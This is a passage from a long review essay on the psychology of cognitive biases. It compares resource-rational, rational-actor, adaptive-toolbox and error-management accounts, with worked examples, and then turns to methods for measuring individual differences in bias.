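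Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring or changing capacity separately from the bias. For example, they can measure people's memory, give them digits to remember or charge them for time, and then see whether the bias changes as predicted. Resource-rational models also do better at explaining the direction of biases, since they predict errors towards the anchor and towards extreme outcomes. But researchers can choose the costs in these models to fit the results. In the earlier example, a step cost of 4 left an error of 39 units. A step cost of 8 would have explained an error of 73 units, and doubling the cost of errors instead would have explained an error of 19. Because the model can fit any single result, fitting one is little evidence for it. The evidence would be stronger if a person's costs, estimated in one task, predicted that person's bias in another.

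Korteling and colleagues also point to biases that don't seem to save effort. "Bank teller and active in the feminist movement" contains more information than "bank teller", yet people judge it the more probable description of Linda. This isn't a strong objection, because the amount of information in an answer is not the same as the effort of reaching it. People see at once that Linda resembles a feminist, but have to stop and think to notice that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

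Biases that persist when people have plenty of time are harder to explain as a way of saving effort. Korteling and colleagues note that people often remain overconfident or superstitious even after learning about these biases. A resource-rational theorist could say that being more accurate still isn't worth the effort. That may be true of throwing salt over one's shoulder, but it is less convincing for a surgeon or investor who loses a great deal through overconfidence. Missing mindware is a better explanation when people don't know how to do better or get too little feedback to learn.

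People sometimes work harder to reach a biased conclusion. Searching an unwelcome study for flaws, for instance, takes more effort than accepting it. The search may be worth the effort to people who value keeping the belief that the study challenges. But then the benefit they weigh against the effort is protecting the belief rather than being accurate, and the desire to protect it explains the direction of the bias.

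## The view that the long list results from a wrong standard of rationality

Jason Collins, the economist who wrote the Works in Progress essay, thinks the problem is the list of biases itself, which explanations based on protecting beliefs, noise and saving effort all take as given. He describes the 200 biases on it as "200 deviations from the wrong model". He means the rational-actor model of economics, in which people know what they want, can work out the best way to get it with the means they have, and have the willpower to follow through.

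Collins compares the list to the epicycles of ancient astronomy. Greek astronomers placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, but Jupiter sometimes moves backwards across the sky, which a planet simply circling the Earth wouldn't do. They therefore had each planet travel on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved along a larger one. This still didn't match what they saw, so they shifted the Earth away from the centre and let the large circle turn at varying speeds. The result was accurate enough for astronomers to use for over a thousand years. Once later astronomers put the Sun at the centre and gave the planets elliptical orbits, the backward motion needed no special explanation, because Jupiter only appears to reverse when the Earth overtakes it.

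### A shared benchmark

This view is about the standard researchers compare people with, and it doesn't imply that the biases have a common cause in the mind. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its background paper on Richard Thaler's Nobel prize in economics, likewise describes the field's findings as systematic deviations from the rational behaviour that standard economics assumes. Similarly, a spell-checker might underline 200 words in a document, some of them typing errors, some surnames and some Welsh words. They have nothing in common except that they aren't in its dictionary, and with a better dictionary it would underline only the typing errors.

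Many of the best-known biases are more like the typing errors. We can see without the rational-actor model that 2,250 is a bad estimate of 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, or that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Collins's argument works better for biases in choice, such as saving too little, where calling something a mistake requires an assumption about what the person wants. His example is someone who buys a fancy car instead of saving for retirement, which may be sensible if the aim is to show off wealth.

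### Explaining any choice afterwards

Collins also complains that the list can explain whatever people do. Suppose Marta is deciding how much to put into her pension. If she saves little, an economist can blame present bias (giving too much weight to the present). If she saves a lot, perhaps she is afraid she would later regret saving too little. If she keeps the money in cash, she is averse to losses, and if she puts it all into one company's shares, she is overconfident. Each explanation sounds reasonable, but the list gives no way of telling beforehand which bias will determine her choice. Collins has the same complaint about economists' models, which often modify the rational-actor model in one way to fit one finding and are rarely tested against each other.

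In *Behavioral Economics*, Thaler (2016) calls the length of the list "both a blessing and a curse" for this reason, but thinks that evidence limits the danger. He argues that experiments support each bias on the list, whereas traditional economists can explain away almost any anomaly with transaction costs that nobody has measured. This is a fair point about traditional economics, but evidence that present bias and fear of regret both exist doesn't show which is stronger in Marta's case.

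### Fifty-three ways to get people to the gym

Collins argues that people who know the list well can't predict which interventions will work, as they should be able to if it were a good guide to behaviour. He cites a 2021 experiment that Katherine Milkman and colleagues called a megastudy, meaning a field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time in one large sample, with one objective measure of success.

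*Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) describes a study in which 30 scientists from 15 universities worked in small teams to design 53 four-week programmes of messages and small rewards. The 61,293 participants were members of an American gym chain who had signed up for help with building an exercise habit. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the programmes or to a control group, which heard nothing further and went to the gym 1.48 times a week on average. Twenty-four programmes had a statistically significant effect, adding 0.14 to 0.40 visits a week, an increase of 9% to 27%. The most successful rewarded people for coming back after a missed workout. According to Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?*, only 8% of the programmes measurably changed behaviour after the four weeks.

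Behavioural practitioners, public health academics and laypeople forecast the results. They overestimated the effects roughly tenfold, and their forecasts were unrelated to the programmes' relative effectiveness.

The Works in Progress essay treats this as a failure of the field, but two months earlier Collins had argued on his blog that the test was too weak to show such a failure. Each forecaster judged only three programmes, and a typical programme received 17 forecasts from laypeople, nine from academics and five from practitioners. The results were also imprecise. With about 1,000 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.32 visits a week, but nearly all the effects lay between 0 and 0.4. *What we learn when we test everything* (Collins, 2024) adds that the data couldn't separate the best programme from about half of the others. Even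 a forecaster who knew the true ranking would therefore have matched these results only loosely.

A later megastudy gives Collins better evidence. It tested 22 text messages reminding nearly 700,000 pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine, and forecasters predicted the vaccination rate for each message. Forecasts by the scientists who designed the messages didn't correlate with the results, while laypeople's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6. Neither group foresaw that the most effective message would be the one telling patients a vaccine was "waiting for you".

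So expertise in biases didn't help the scientists rank these messages, and may even have distracted them. But no forecaster used a rival theory with a different standard of rationality, so there's no evidence that one would have done better. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) acknowledge in *A guide to megastudies* that organisers have so far collected ideas "bottom up" from researchers, without trying to cover the theoretical possibilities systematically.

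### What Collins wants from a better theory

Collins thinks that a promising theory would have four features. It would be about reducing error, of which bias is only one part. It would assume that people have limited computing power, as resource-rational models do. It would consider a decision rule together with the environment in which people use it. And it would draw on several sciences, especially evolutionary biology and computer science. (*Economics and epicycles*, a journal article, makes the same comparison with astronomy and proposes evolutionary biology as the replacement.)

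His example from biology is the endowment effect, in which people value something more because they own it. Sarah Brosnan and colleagues found that chimpanzees showed this effect with peanut butter and juice but not with toys. They showed it with tools for getting food, but only when there was food to get. The rational-actor model doesn't explain this pattern, but an evolutionary theory could if bad trades of food harmed our ancestors more than bad trades of other things.

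Collins takes the idea of temporal difference learning from computer science. A chess program that uses this method estimates its chance of winning after every move and learns from each change in the estimate, instead of waiting until the game is over. The brain's dopamine system seems to work in a similar way, responding to whether things turn out better or worse than expected. This may be why people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by their total wealth.

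These are interesting leads, but they explain two separate effects from two separate fields. Collins has described what a theory should be like and doesn't claim to have one.

### How a biased rule can be more accurate

The first of the four features has a precise mathematical basis. In statistics, a rule's bias is the difference between its average estimate and the truth, and its variance is how much the estimates scatter around their own average. Variance arises because a rule gives different answers when it has different samples to learn from. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use a standard formula to show how the two combine:

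expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

The last term is random variation in the thing being predicted, which no rule can remove.

Suppose a baker starts supplying a new café and wants to know how many loaves it sells on an average Saturday. The true average is 50, and the variance from week to week is 25. One rule is to use the first Saturday's sales as the estimate. This estimate is unbiased, because it is right on average, but it has a variance of 25.

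Another rule is to start from 55, the average at her other cafés, and move 40% of the way towards the first Saturday's figure. If the café sells 45 loaves, she estimates 51. Over many possible first Saturdays, her estimates would average 53, so the rule has a bias of 3. But the variance falls to 0.4² × 25 = 4. Her expected squared error is 3² + 4 = 13, compared with 25 for the unbiased rule. (If she wants to predict next Saturday's sales, irreducible noise adds 25 to both, which gives 38 and 50.) She can't remove the bias by subtracting 3 from every estimate, because she would need to know the true average to know that the bias is 3.

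To a psychologist, the baker's rule would look like anchoring, yet she is better off than if she had adjusted fully. This depends on the circumstances, though:

| Situation | Unbiased rule | Biased rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts from 55, sees one Saturday | 25 | 13 |
| Starts from 70, sees one Saturday | 25 | 148 |
| Starts from 55, sees the average of 25 Saturdays | 1 | 9.16 |

The biased rule is much worse if the starting number is far off, or if she has plenty of data and still moves only 40% of the way.

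Gigerenzer and Brighton give a similar example with temperatures. They invented a place where the temperature over the year follows a cubic curve, took samples of 30 noisy readings and fitted curves of different complexity. A quadratic curve is biased because it is too simple to match the true pattern, while a curve of degree 10 is flexible enough to be unbiased. But the degree-10 curve also fits the noise in the sample, and it predicted new temperatures less accurately than the quadratic.

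This shows that a bias can be worth having, but not that any particular bias on the list is. The baker's starting number helps because other cafés are informative about this one, whereas a wheel of fortune gives no information about how many African countries are in the United Nations.

### Catching a ball

Collins's example of a successful simple rule is the gaze heuristic, which people use to catch a ball that is already high in the air. They fix their eyes on the ball, start running, and adjust their speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. If the angle is 45°, for instance, the ball's height above their eyes always equals its horizontal distance from them, so the distance reaches zero just as the ball comes down to them. They don't need to know the ball's speed or spin, or how strong the wind is. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that dogs catching Frisbees also keep a constant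 angle.

A player who follows this rule may run in a curve, or back away and then come forward again. Collins suggests that one could call this strange path a bias. But it's only a bias in comparison with running straight to the landing spot, and hardly anyone would judge a fielder who caught the ball by that standard. The example shows that people can do well without complicated calculation. It gives weaker support to the idea that psychologists have mislabelled good rules as biases, since this rule isn't on their lists of biases.

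The condition that the ball is already high matters too. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist (not the Simon who wrote with Read), compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the environment as one blade and the decision maker's computational abilities as the other. Looking at only one blade won't explain how the scissors cut. The availability heuristic may work well for judging dangers if someone hears only about deaths in their own village, but it works badly for someone who watches news reports of unusual deaths from all over the world. The rule is the same in both cases, so "biased" describes how it fits the environment.

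Brighton (2020) concludes that psychologists should judge rationality by how well a rule predicts rather than by whether it obeys the axioms of probability. By that standard, the baker's rule is rational at the new café, but the news watcher is still wrong about the dangers. An evolutionary explanation doesn't make the news watcher right. *On the limited policy relevance of evolutionary explanations* (2022) argues that a bias can have a plausible evolutionary origin and still do people serious harm.

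### Thaler's reply

Thaler doesn't expect "some new grand behavioral theory" to replace the rational-actor model. He thinks behavioural theories will be more like engineering, a collection of practical improvements that make predictions better. NeuroLogica Blog's *Do We Need a New Theory of Decision Making?* (2022), a response to Collins, gives a possible reason. If many influences push decisions in different directions, much as in a noisy committee, then the theory is messy because it describes a messy process.

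Thaler calls the rational-actor model "highly implausible" as a description of people, so Collins isn't quite right to present him as thinking that it may be the best model we can get. Thaler argues that economists use one theory both to work out the best choice and to predict what people will choose. He would keep the rational model for the first purpose and develop separate theories, based on evidence, for the second.

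This distinction exposes a weakness in the comparison with astronomy. Planets can't make mistakes, so if Jupiter departs from a model, the model must be wrong, but a person who departs from a model of good decisions may be the one making the mistake. Collins is right that 200 deviations make the rational-actor model a poor description of behavior, but they don't by themselves make it a poor standard.

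The list has also been useful without a theory to unify it. Thaler describes a company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Enrollment within the first year rose from 49% to 86%. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi also designed a plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which workers agree now to raise their savings rate later, ideally at their next pay rise. The delay helps people with present bias, and linking the increase to a pay rise helps people who hate losses, because their pay doesn't fall. Inertia then keeps them in the plan. Savings rates more than tripled in three years at the first company where Thaler and Benartzi studied it.

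Collins accepts that the list has practical uses, as Ptolemy's astronomy did. But a policy's success doesn't show which biases caused the behaviour it changed. Thaler's account of Save More Tomorrow names present bias, loss aversion and a preference for the status quo. *On the limited policy relevance of evolutionary explanations* suggests that automatic enrolment might counteract present bias, overconfidence and the availability heuristic. A policy can work whichever of these explanations is right, so its success does little to explain why people save too little.

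### Errors that survive a change of standard

Some errors remain whatever people want, because their own answers conflict. Thaler gives an example from Kahneman and Tversky's research. People had to make two choices at the same time:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

In the first choice, 84% took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. Together, these two popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another group saw the combined options, everyone chose the better one.

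Loving risk, hating it or caring mainly about status does not give a person a reason to give up $10 for nothing. The mistake could be excusable under a standard that accounts for mental effort, since combining the gambles takes some arithmetic that people may not have thought worth doing. That excuse is less convincing when people could be consistent without doing any arithmetic.

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between bets such as a 35/36 chance of $10 and an 11/36 chance of $30, and to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Most of those who preferred the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but values it at $9 and the riskier one at $11. If they own the riskier bet, a trader can swap it for the safer one, buy that for $9 and sell them back the riskier one for $11, leaving them with their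 original bet and $2 less. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists had made a mistake, and repeated the experiment in 1979 with real money. Thaler reports that people paid more attention to their choices, but these preference reversals became more common.

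## The view that biases have several separate causes

Like Collins, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that researchers often compare people with the wrong standard. In *Why Heuristics Work*, Gigerenzer (2008) also compares the mind to a toolbox of simple rules, each suited to only some problems. A rule leads to systematic errors when someone uses it on a problem it doesn't suit. Different rules fail in different situations, so on this view there is no reason to expect all the errors to have the same cause.

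Gigerenzer calls this collection of rules the adaptive toolbox. He wants psychologists to describe each rule by what information a person looks up and in what order, when they stop looking, and how they use what they found to choose. He lists ten rules that people probably use, including leaving a default setting alone and dividing money equally among the available options.

### Deciding on one good reason

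The best-known rule in the toolbox is take-the-best. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) illustrates it with the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who has heard of only one city picks it, and someone who has heard of neither guesses. Someone who knows both goes through a list of cues, starting with the most valid. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city when it applies to only one of the two. For example, when only one city has a team in the top football league, that city is larger 87% of the time.

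Suppose Lena has heard of both cities and knows these facts about them:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National capital | 1.00 | No | No |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | No | No |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | Yes | No |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | No | Yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | No | Yes |
| Has a university | 0.71 | No | Yes |

The first two cues don't separate the cities, so she moves on to football. City A has a team and City B doesn't, so she stops and chooses A. She never considers the three cues that favour B. If she had counted the cues in favour of each city, a rule called tallying, she would have chosen B by three to one.

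Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest German cities, using a computer to simulate people who knew different amounts about them. Although take-the-best ignores some of the available information, it was at least as accurate as methods that used all of it, including multiple regression, a standard statistical method for weighting cues.

The rule about recognizing a city makes a stranger prediction, that learning more city names can make people less accurate. Suppose someone recognizes half the cities and knows nothing else about them. In about half of all pairs, they recognize exactly one city, and choosing it is right about 80% of the time, a figure from a pilot study of 26 students in Chicago. In the other pairs they have to guess, so they get about 65% right overall. If they then learned the names of all the other cities, they would have to guess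 every time and would fall to 50%. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that American and German students both did slightly better on the other country's cities than on their own.

The simulation shows that take-the-best works, but not that people use it. There is some evidence that they sometimes do. In experiments Gigerenzer cites, more people followed take-the-best when the cues differed greatly in validity, which is when it works best. People also sometimes set such rules aside. In 2003 Oppenheimer asked people at Stanford whether Heingjing, an invented city, was larger than Chernobyl or than Sausalito, a small town nearby. Many chose Heingjing. They recognized Chernobyl only because of the nuclear accident, and they already knew that Sausalito was small. Gigerenzer infers that people check whether a rule suits the problem before they use it. That seems right, but this check is an extra process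 that the rule doesn't describe.

Bröder and Schiffer found that people chose rules fairly well in a new situation but tended to keep using a familiar rule after the experimenters changed the task. A toolbox of rules can produce a bias in this way. For example, someone who has learned to rely on the best cue will make predictable mistakes once several weaker cues matter more.

### The complaint about labels

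Gigerenzer contrasts take-the-best with availability and representativeness, which he thinks don't describe a process. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) argues that these names explain too little, because nobody has specified when people use the heuristics or what steps they follow. It argues that they also explain too much, because a researcher can fit one of them to almost any result. For example, a researcher can attribute neglect of a base rate to representativeness, and excessive weight on it to anchoring.

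In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) still argues that Tversky's later work used labels in place of models. He also reports that he and two colleagues found no systematic availability bias when they tried to repeat Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 study, in which people judged how often certain letters appear in different positions in words.

The complaint is only partly fair. Tversky and Kahneman replied that researchers can measure representativeness without defining it in advance. They did this with the Linda problem, and because the rankings by resemblance and by probability could have differed, it was a real test of what information people use. But researchers can't use that result to predict whether people will judge a new problem by resemblance or start from a number. Take-the-best is at least an attempt to answer questions of that kind.

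### When one mistake costs more than another

Error management theory gives a different reason why people have many biases. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, argue that if one mistake regularly harmed our ancestors more than its opposite, natural selection would have favoured a bias towards the less harmful mistake. The harm from each mistake differs from one area of life to another, so the biases should differ too.

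Someone walking through long grass might see 1,000 thin brown shapes over the years, of which 100 are snakes and 900 are sticks. Each step back from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy. A balanced detector misjudges 10% of each, so it misses 10 snakes and reacts to 90 sticks. A more sensitive detector misses only one snake but reacts to 400 sticks.

| | Balanced detector | Jumpy detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
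| Snakes missed | 10 | 1 |
| Sticks mistaken for snakes | 90 | 400 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 401 |
| Cost if each missed snake costs 50 | 590 | 450 |
| Cost if each missed snake costs 2 | 110 | 402 |

The jumpy detector makes four times as many mistakes, but it is cheaper to have if snakes are dangerous.

To find the best threshold, Haselton and Nettle use a formula from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. If correct judgments cost nothing, a person should treat the shape as a snake when

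P(E given snake) / P(E given stick) > [P(stick) / P(snake)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

With the numbers above, and a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 9 × 1/50, or 0.18. The person should therefore step back even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like what they saw. Since snakes are also rarer than sticks, the person should step back from anything with more than about a 2% chance of being a snake.

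Haselton and Nettle call any threshold other than 1 a bias. This definition is odd because it makes paying proper attention to base rates a bias. Sticks are so common here that someone who only wanted to be right as often as possible would need a threshold of 9.

The same formula can favour doubt instead of alarm. Haselton and Nettle consider a woman judging whether a man will stay and help to raise a child. Suppose 40% of men desert, trusting a man who will desert does 30 units of harm, and rejecting one who would stay does 5. The threshold is then (0.4/0.6) × (30/5), or 4, so she should want strong evidence before believing him. In the studies they cite, women read less commitment into men's signs of it than men said they intended. Men overestimated women's sexual interest, but women didn't overestimate men's in the same way.

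Other biases are also specific. People overestimate how often electric shocks follow pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of flowers or even damaged electrical outlets. After getting sick once, many animals avoid the food they ate beforehand, but vampire bats, whose only food is always fresh, don't learn to. Johnson and colleagues (2013) note that researchers in several disciplines have independently found error management biases, and take this as a sign that the phenomenon is robust.

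Haselton and Nettle think that these biases come from many separate mental systems, which natural selection has shaped in the same way. An experiment by Maner and colleagues fits this idea. Participants, most of them white, watched frightening or romantic film clips and then looked for hidden emotions in photographs of faces that were actually neutral. After the frightening clips, they saw more anger in men's faces, especially those of Black and Arab men, but no more sexual arousal. After the romantic clips, men saw more arousal in women's faces, particularly attractive ones, but women didn't see more arousal in anyone's face. The two biases can evidently change separately, but this may not require two systems. A single process could give the same result if fear simply brought anger to mind.

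A more serious problem is that nobody can measure how much harm different mistakes did to our ancestors. Haselton and Nettle mostly describe the harm as "low" or "high", often for biases that psychologists had already found. They also have to explain why people underestimate their risk of illness, when the theory seems to predict excessive caution about danger. They answer that people are too optimistic about their own efforts to stay healthy, a mistake that does little harm if it makes them try. They may be right, but the theory could have explained the opposite result at least as easily.

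McKay and Efferson distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. Someone can step back from a shape while correctly believing that it is 98% likely to be a stick, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The fact that some mistakes are worse than others therefore explains why people act cautiously, but not why they would be wrong about the odds. McKay and Efferson think the theory's new claim is that avoiding the worse mistakes can depend on distorted beliefs. They think this claim makes sense only if people have a limited ability to form Bayesian beliefs.

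Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive rationality*, sort biases into three groups that can overlap. They attribute some biases to generally useful heuristics and others to error management, in which people favor the less harmful of two possible errors. They think a third group, including some cases of base-rate neglect, arises because experimenters set unnatural problems or judge the answers by the wrong standard.

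### Two kinds of anchoring

Even a single named bias, such as anchoring, may have more than one cause. Epley and Gilovich argued that people adjust from anchors they think of themselves but not from numbers someone else supplies, based partly on experiments they published in 2001. In one, they asked people how they had reached their answers. When estimating the year George Washington became president, people often said they had started from 1776, when America declared independence, and moved to a later date. They seldom described adjusting in this way when the experimenters had supplied the starting number.

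In another experiment, people answered questions while nodding or shaking their heads. Epley and Gilovich expected nodding to make people readier to accept whatever value they were considering, and so stop adjusting sooner. When people had generated the anchor themselves, those who nodded stayed closer to it than those who shook their heads. Head movements made no clear difference when the anchor was supplied.

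Anchors supplied by an experimenter may instead work by bringing certain facts to mind. Mussweiler and Strack asked Germans whether their country's average temperature was above or below a given figure. People given a high figure were then quicker to recognize words connected with summer, and those given a low figure were quicker to recognize words connected with winter. Someone already thinking about summer may give a higher estimate without adjusting from the anchor.

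Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson challenged this division in 2010. People usually know which way to adjust from an anchor they generated themselves. For example, someone who starts from 1776 to estimate when Washington became president knows the answer is later. People often don't know whether a supplied number is too high or too low, so thinking harder may move some of them up and others down. When Simmons and colleagues told people which way to adjust, paying them for accuracy made them move further from supplied anchors as well. One adjustment process could therefore explain why effort had seemed to matter only for self-generated anchors.

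The later studies that failed to find effects of warnings and time pressure have also weakened the evidence for adjustment. It is still plausible that anchoring has two causes, but Epley and Gilovich's experiments are no longer strong evidence that it does.

### A few principles instead of many rules

Some accounts lie between one mechanism and a large toolbox. In 1991 the psychologist Hal Arkes divided errors of judgment into three types:

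- *Strategy-based errors* come from using a rough method because a better one would take too much effort.
- *Association-based errors* occur because one thought automatically brings up others. Knowing how an election ended, for instance, brings to mind the reasons for that result, which then seems to have been predictable.
- *Psychophysical errors* occur because people respond less and less to each further unit of the same thing. Someone who has already lost £10,000 on a project hardly feels the next £100, so they keep paying.

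Rewarding people for accuracy should reduce strategy-based errors, because it makes the better method worth the effort. It should have little effect on association-based errors, because people can't stop associations from forming by trying harder. Paying people didn't reduce the wheel of fortune's influence on their estimates, which suggests that this influence isn't a strategy-based error.

Stanovich's taxonomy, by contrast, classifies failures of thinking, so two people can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Of the doctors who answered 95% to the question about the rare disease, some may have said the first number that came to mind, while others may have lost track of the calculation or never learned it. If so, the term "base-rate neglect" describes their error but doesn't explain it.

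Korteling and colleagues trace biases to four principles that they think apply to all networks of neurons, including the brain:

| Principle | Effect on judgment | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | People see patterns and connections, even in coincidences | Superstition, illusion of control, conjunction fallacy |
| Compatibility | People more easily take in what fits their present thoughts | Confirmation bias, sunk cost fallacy |
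| Retainment | People can't fully discard information once they have taken it in | Anchoring, hindsight bias, endowment effect |
| Focus | People rely on what stands out and overlook what is missing | Availability, overconfidence, fundamental attribution error |

Association is the most basic of the four. When neurons are repeatedly active at the same time, the connections between them grow stronger. A gambler who happens to touch a charm before a few wins may come to link the two through this process alone. Korteling and colleagues explain hindsight bias in a similar way. Learning how something turned out changes the same connections that stored the person's earlier view, so that view is no longer stored in its original form.

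This goes further than most accounts in suggesting how the brain might produce biases. But Korteling and colleagues say that one bias can come from several of the principles, which makes the scheme difficult to test. Retainment and focus can also lead to opposite predictions. In the cab problem, people read that 15% of the cabs are Blue. Under retainment, this figure should affect their answer, but under focus, they should overlook it in favour of the witness. Without a way to determine beforehand which principle will have the stronger effect, the scheme can explain the usual answer of 80% but couldn't have predicted it.

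### One system with several parts

A computer model can show how several causes work together. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* (Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues, 2013) describes one built in ACT-R. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a program that simulates general mental processes, such as retrieving memories, and that researchers can apply to many tasks.

The task resembled the work of an intelligence analyst. In one version, people saw a map of events caused by four groups and estimated how likely each group was to have caused a new event. Suppose the correct Bayesian probabilities are 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. Lebiere and colleagues used the term confirmation bias for estimates that were too concentrated, such as 80%, 10%, 6% and 4%. They classed estimates that were too even, such as 30%, 25%, 23% and 22%, as anchoring, because people seemed not to have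 moved far enough from giving every group an equal chance.

In some versions, people also divided 100 units of resources among the groups, and their score was the number they had given to the correct group. With the probabilities above, giving everything to the most likely group earns the highest average score, 50. Someone who makes the mistake called probability matching, and divides the units 50, 25, 15 and 10, scores only 34.5 on average.

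Lebiere and colleagues report that the model predicted both of these estimation biases, as well as probability matching and representativeness, and how strong each would be, although they hadn't programmed the biases in. They also tested the model on a second set of data they didn't have when they first built it. They attribute the biases to an interaction among the task's structure, the architecture's mechanisms and limits, and the strategies people use to cope with both.

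The same memory system can contribute to several biases, yet a change of strategy might remove one and leave the others, so it would be misleading to count the model as either one mechanism or four. The number of biases is also somewhat inflated, because estimates that are too concentrated and estimates that are too even are opposite errors on one scale. Overly concentrated estimates also aren't quite what psychologists usually mean by confirmation bias, since a person could make them without having favoured any group beforehand. The modellers chose the strategies, so part of the model's success may depend on those choices.

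### How many rules are too many?

Pluralists can accept that these separate rules and systems share a deeper principle, because mechanisms can follow the same principle and still be separate. Someone who favours a single explanation could point out that error management applies the same formula to errors about snakes and errors about suitors, and that all of Gigerenzer's rules ignore some information. But smoke alarms and burglar alarms also share a principle. Both tend to give false alarms because missing a fire or a burglar is worse, yet replacing the smoke sensor won't reduce the burglar alarm's false alarms.

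The reply is stronger when applied to how people choose a rule from the toolbox. Gigerenzer suggests that people learn which rule to use from rewards and from other people, and that evolution has settled some choices. He admits that psychologists know little about how people select rules, but suspects that selection follows several principles rather than one. If a single learning process made most of the choices, a weakness in it could cause errors across many tasks, even though the rules were separate.

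Pluralists also need to limit the number of rules, or they could invent a new one for every result. Gigerenzer argues that people make new rules by changing one step of an old one. For example, someone who isn't sure which cue is best may stop only when two cues point to the same answer. This keeps the list of steps short, but the number of possible rules still grows quickly. Four ways of searching, three of stopping and three of deciding would allow 36 rules.

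A better limit is to require that each rule cover several kinds of problem and that researchers state in advance when people will use it. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, call the rules domain-specific, but Gigerenzer also says that their range is neither very narrow nor fully general. The rule of dividing equally, for instance, applies both to investing money and to sharing with friends. Take-the-best meets the second requirement, because people should use it often when one cue is much better than the rest and switch to tallying when the cues are about equally good. Error management theory has a harder time meeting that requirement, since its predictions depend on how damaging different errors were for our ancestors, which researchers can only estimate.

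## Whether people prone to one bias are prone to others

To test whether biases share a mechanism, psychologists have given the same participants several bias tests and measured how strongly the scores correlate. If one process produces both the gambler's fallacy and the tendency to keep putting money into hopeless projects, and that process is stronger in some people than in others, people who make one error should tend to make the other. There should be little correlation between the two errors if they come from separate rules and systems.

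Researchers measure whether people prone to one bias are prone to another by correlating their scores on the two. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they have no such relationship, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4%. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that about 56% of people who are above average on one bias are also above average on the other, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

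### Giving each person a score

In the wheel of fortune experiment, each participant saw only one number, so nobody can tell how strongly it affected any one of them. Measuring that requires asking the same person twice, as Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov did in *Individual differences in cognitive biases* (2015). Berthet later used their method with questions such as how many babies are born in France on an average day. Suppose Hugo first guesses 2,000. The computer multiplies his guess by a preset number, say 1.5, and asks whether the true figure is above or below the result, 3,000, which serves as the anchor. If he then changes his guess to 2,400, he has moved 40% of the way to the anchor and scores 0.4.

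Asking someone twice can weaken a bias, because they may notice the connection between the questions and try to be consistent. The answers are also hard to score. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) describes a test that counted every wrong answer to a slot machine question as the gambler's fallacy. But someone who thinks a player is more likely than usual to win after three wins in a row has made the opposite mistake. A score that combines the two mistakes can't measure either well.

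### How unreliable tests hide a correlation

A test's reliability is how far it gives the same person the same score when repeated. If the reliability is 0.5, half of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the other half is luck. Luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on another, so it adds to the variation in both without adding to what they have in common. This makes the observed correlation lower than the true one. The standard correction is

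true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5 and their scores correlate at 0.15, the true correlation is 0.15 / √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.30. The variation the two biases share rises from about 2% to 9%.

Researchers often can't tell how much to correct correlations between biases for measurement error. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies with 58,808 participants in total and found tests of individual differences for 41 biases. Of the 78 studies that used several questions per bias, only 14 reported how reliable the scores were. The reported figures were mostly above 0.70, the usual minimum, but tests of framing and sunk costs repeatedly did worse. For sunk costs, the figures ranged from 0.03 to 0.76.

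Nearly all of these figures measure how consistent a person's answers are within one sitting, which is a weaker requirement than getting the same result months later. For one test of framing in the inventory, the figures within a sitting were 0.76 and 0.85, but people's scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.45. The lower figure matters more for judging whether people have a lasting tendency to be biased, so the 0.5 in the example above is realistic.

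A bias can also be very strong and still be hard to measure in individuals. If everyone moved exactly 40% of the way to the anchor, the experiment would show a strong anchoring effect, but people's scores couldn't correlate with anything because they would all be the same. Berthet and de Gardelle mention this "reliability paradox", although they conclude that researchers can usually overcome it by asking enough questions.

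### What a factor is

Ten tests give 45 correlations, which are hard to interpret one by one. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few unmeasured dimensions, called factors, that would account for them. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. If two tests are related only through one factor, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings on it.

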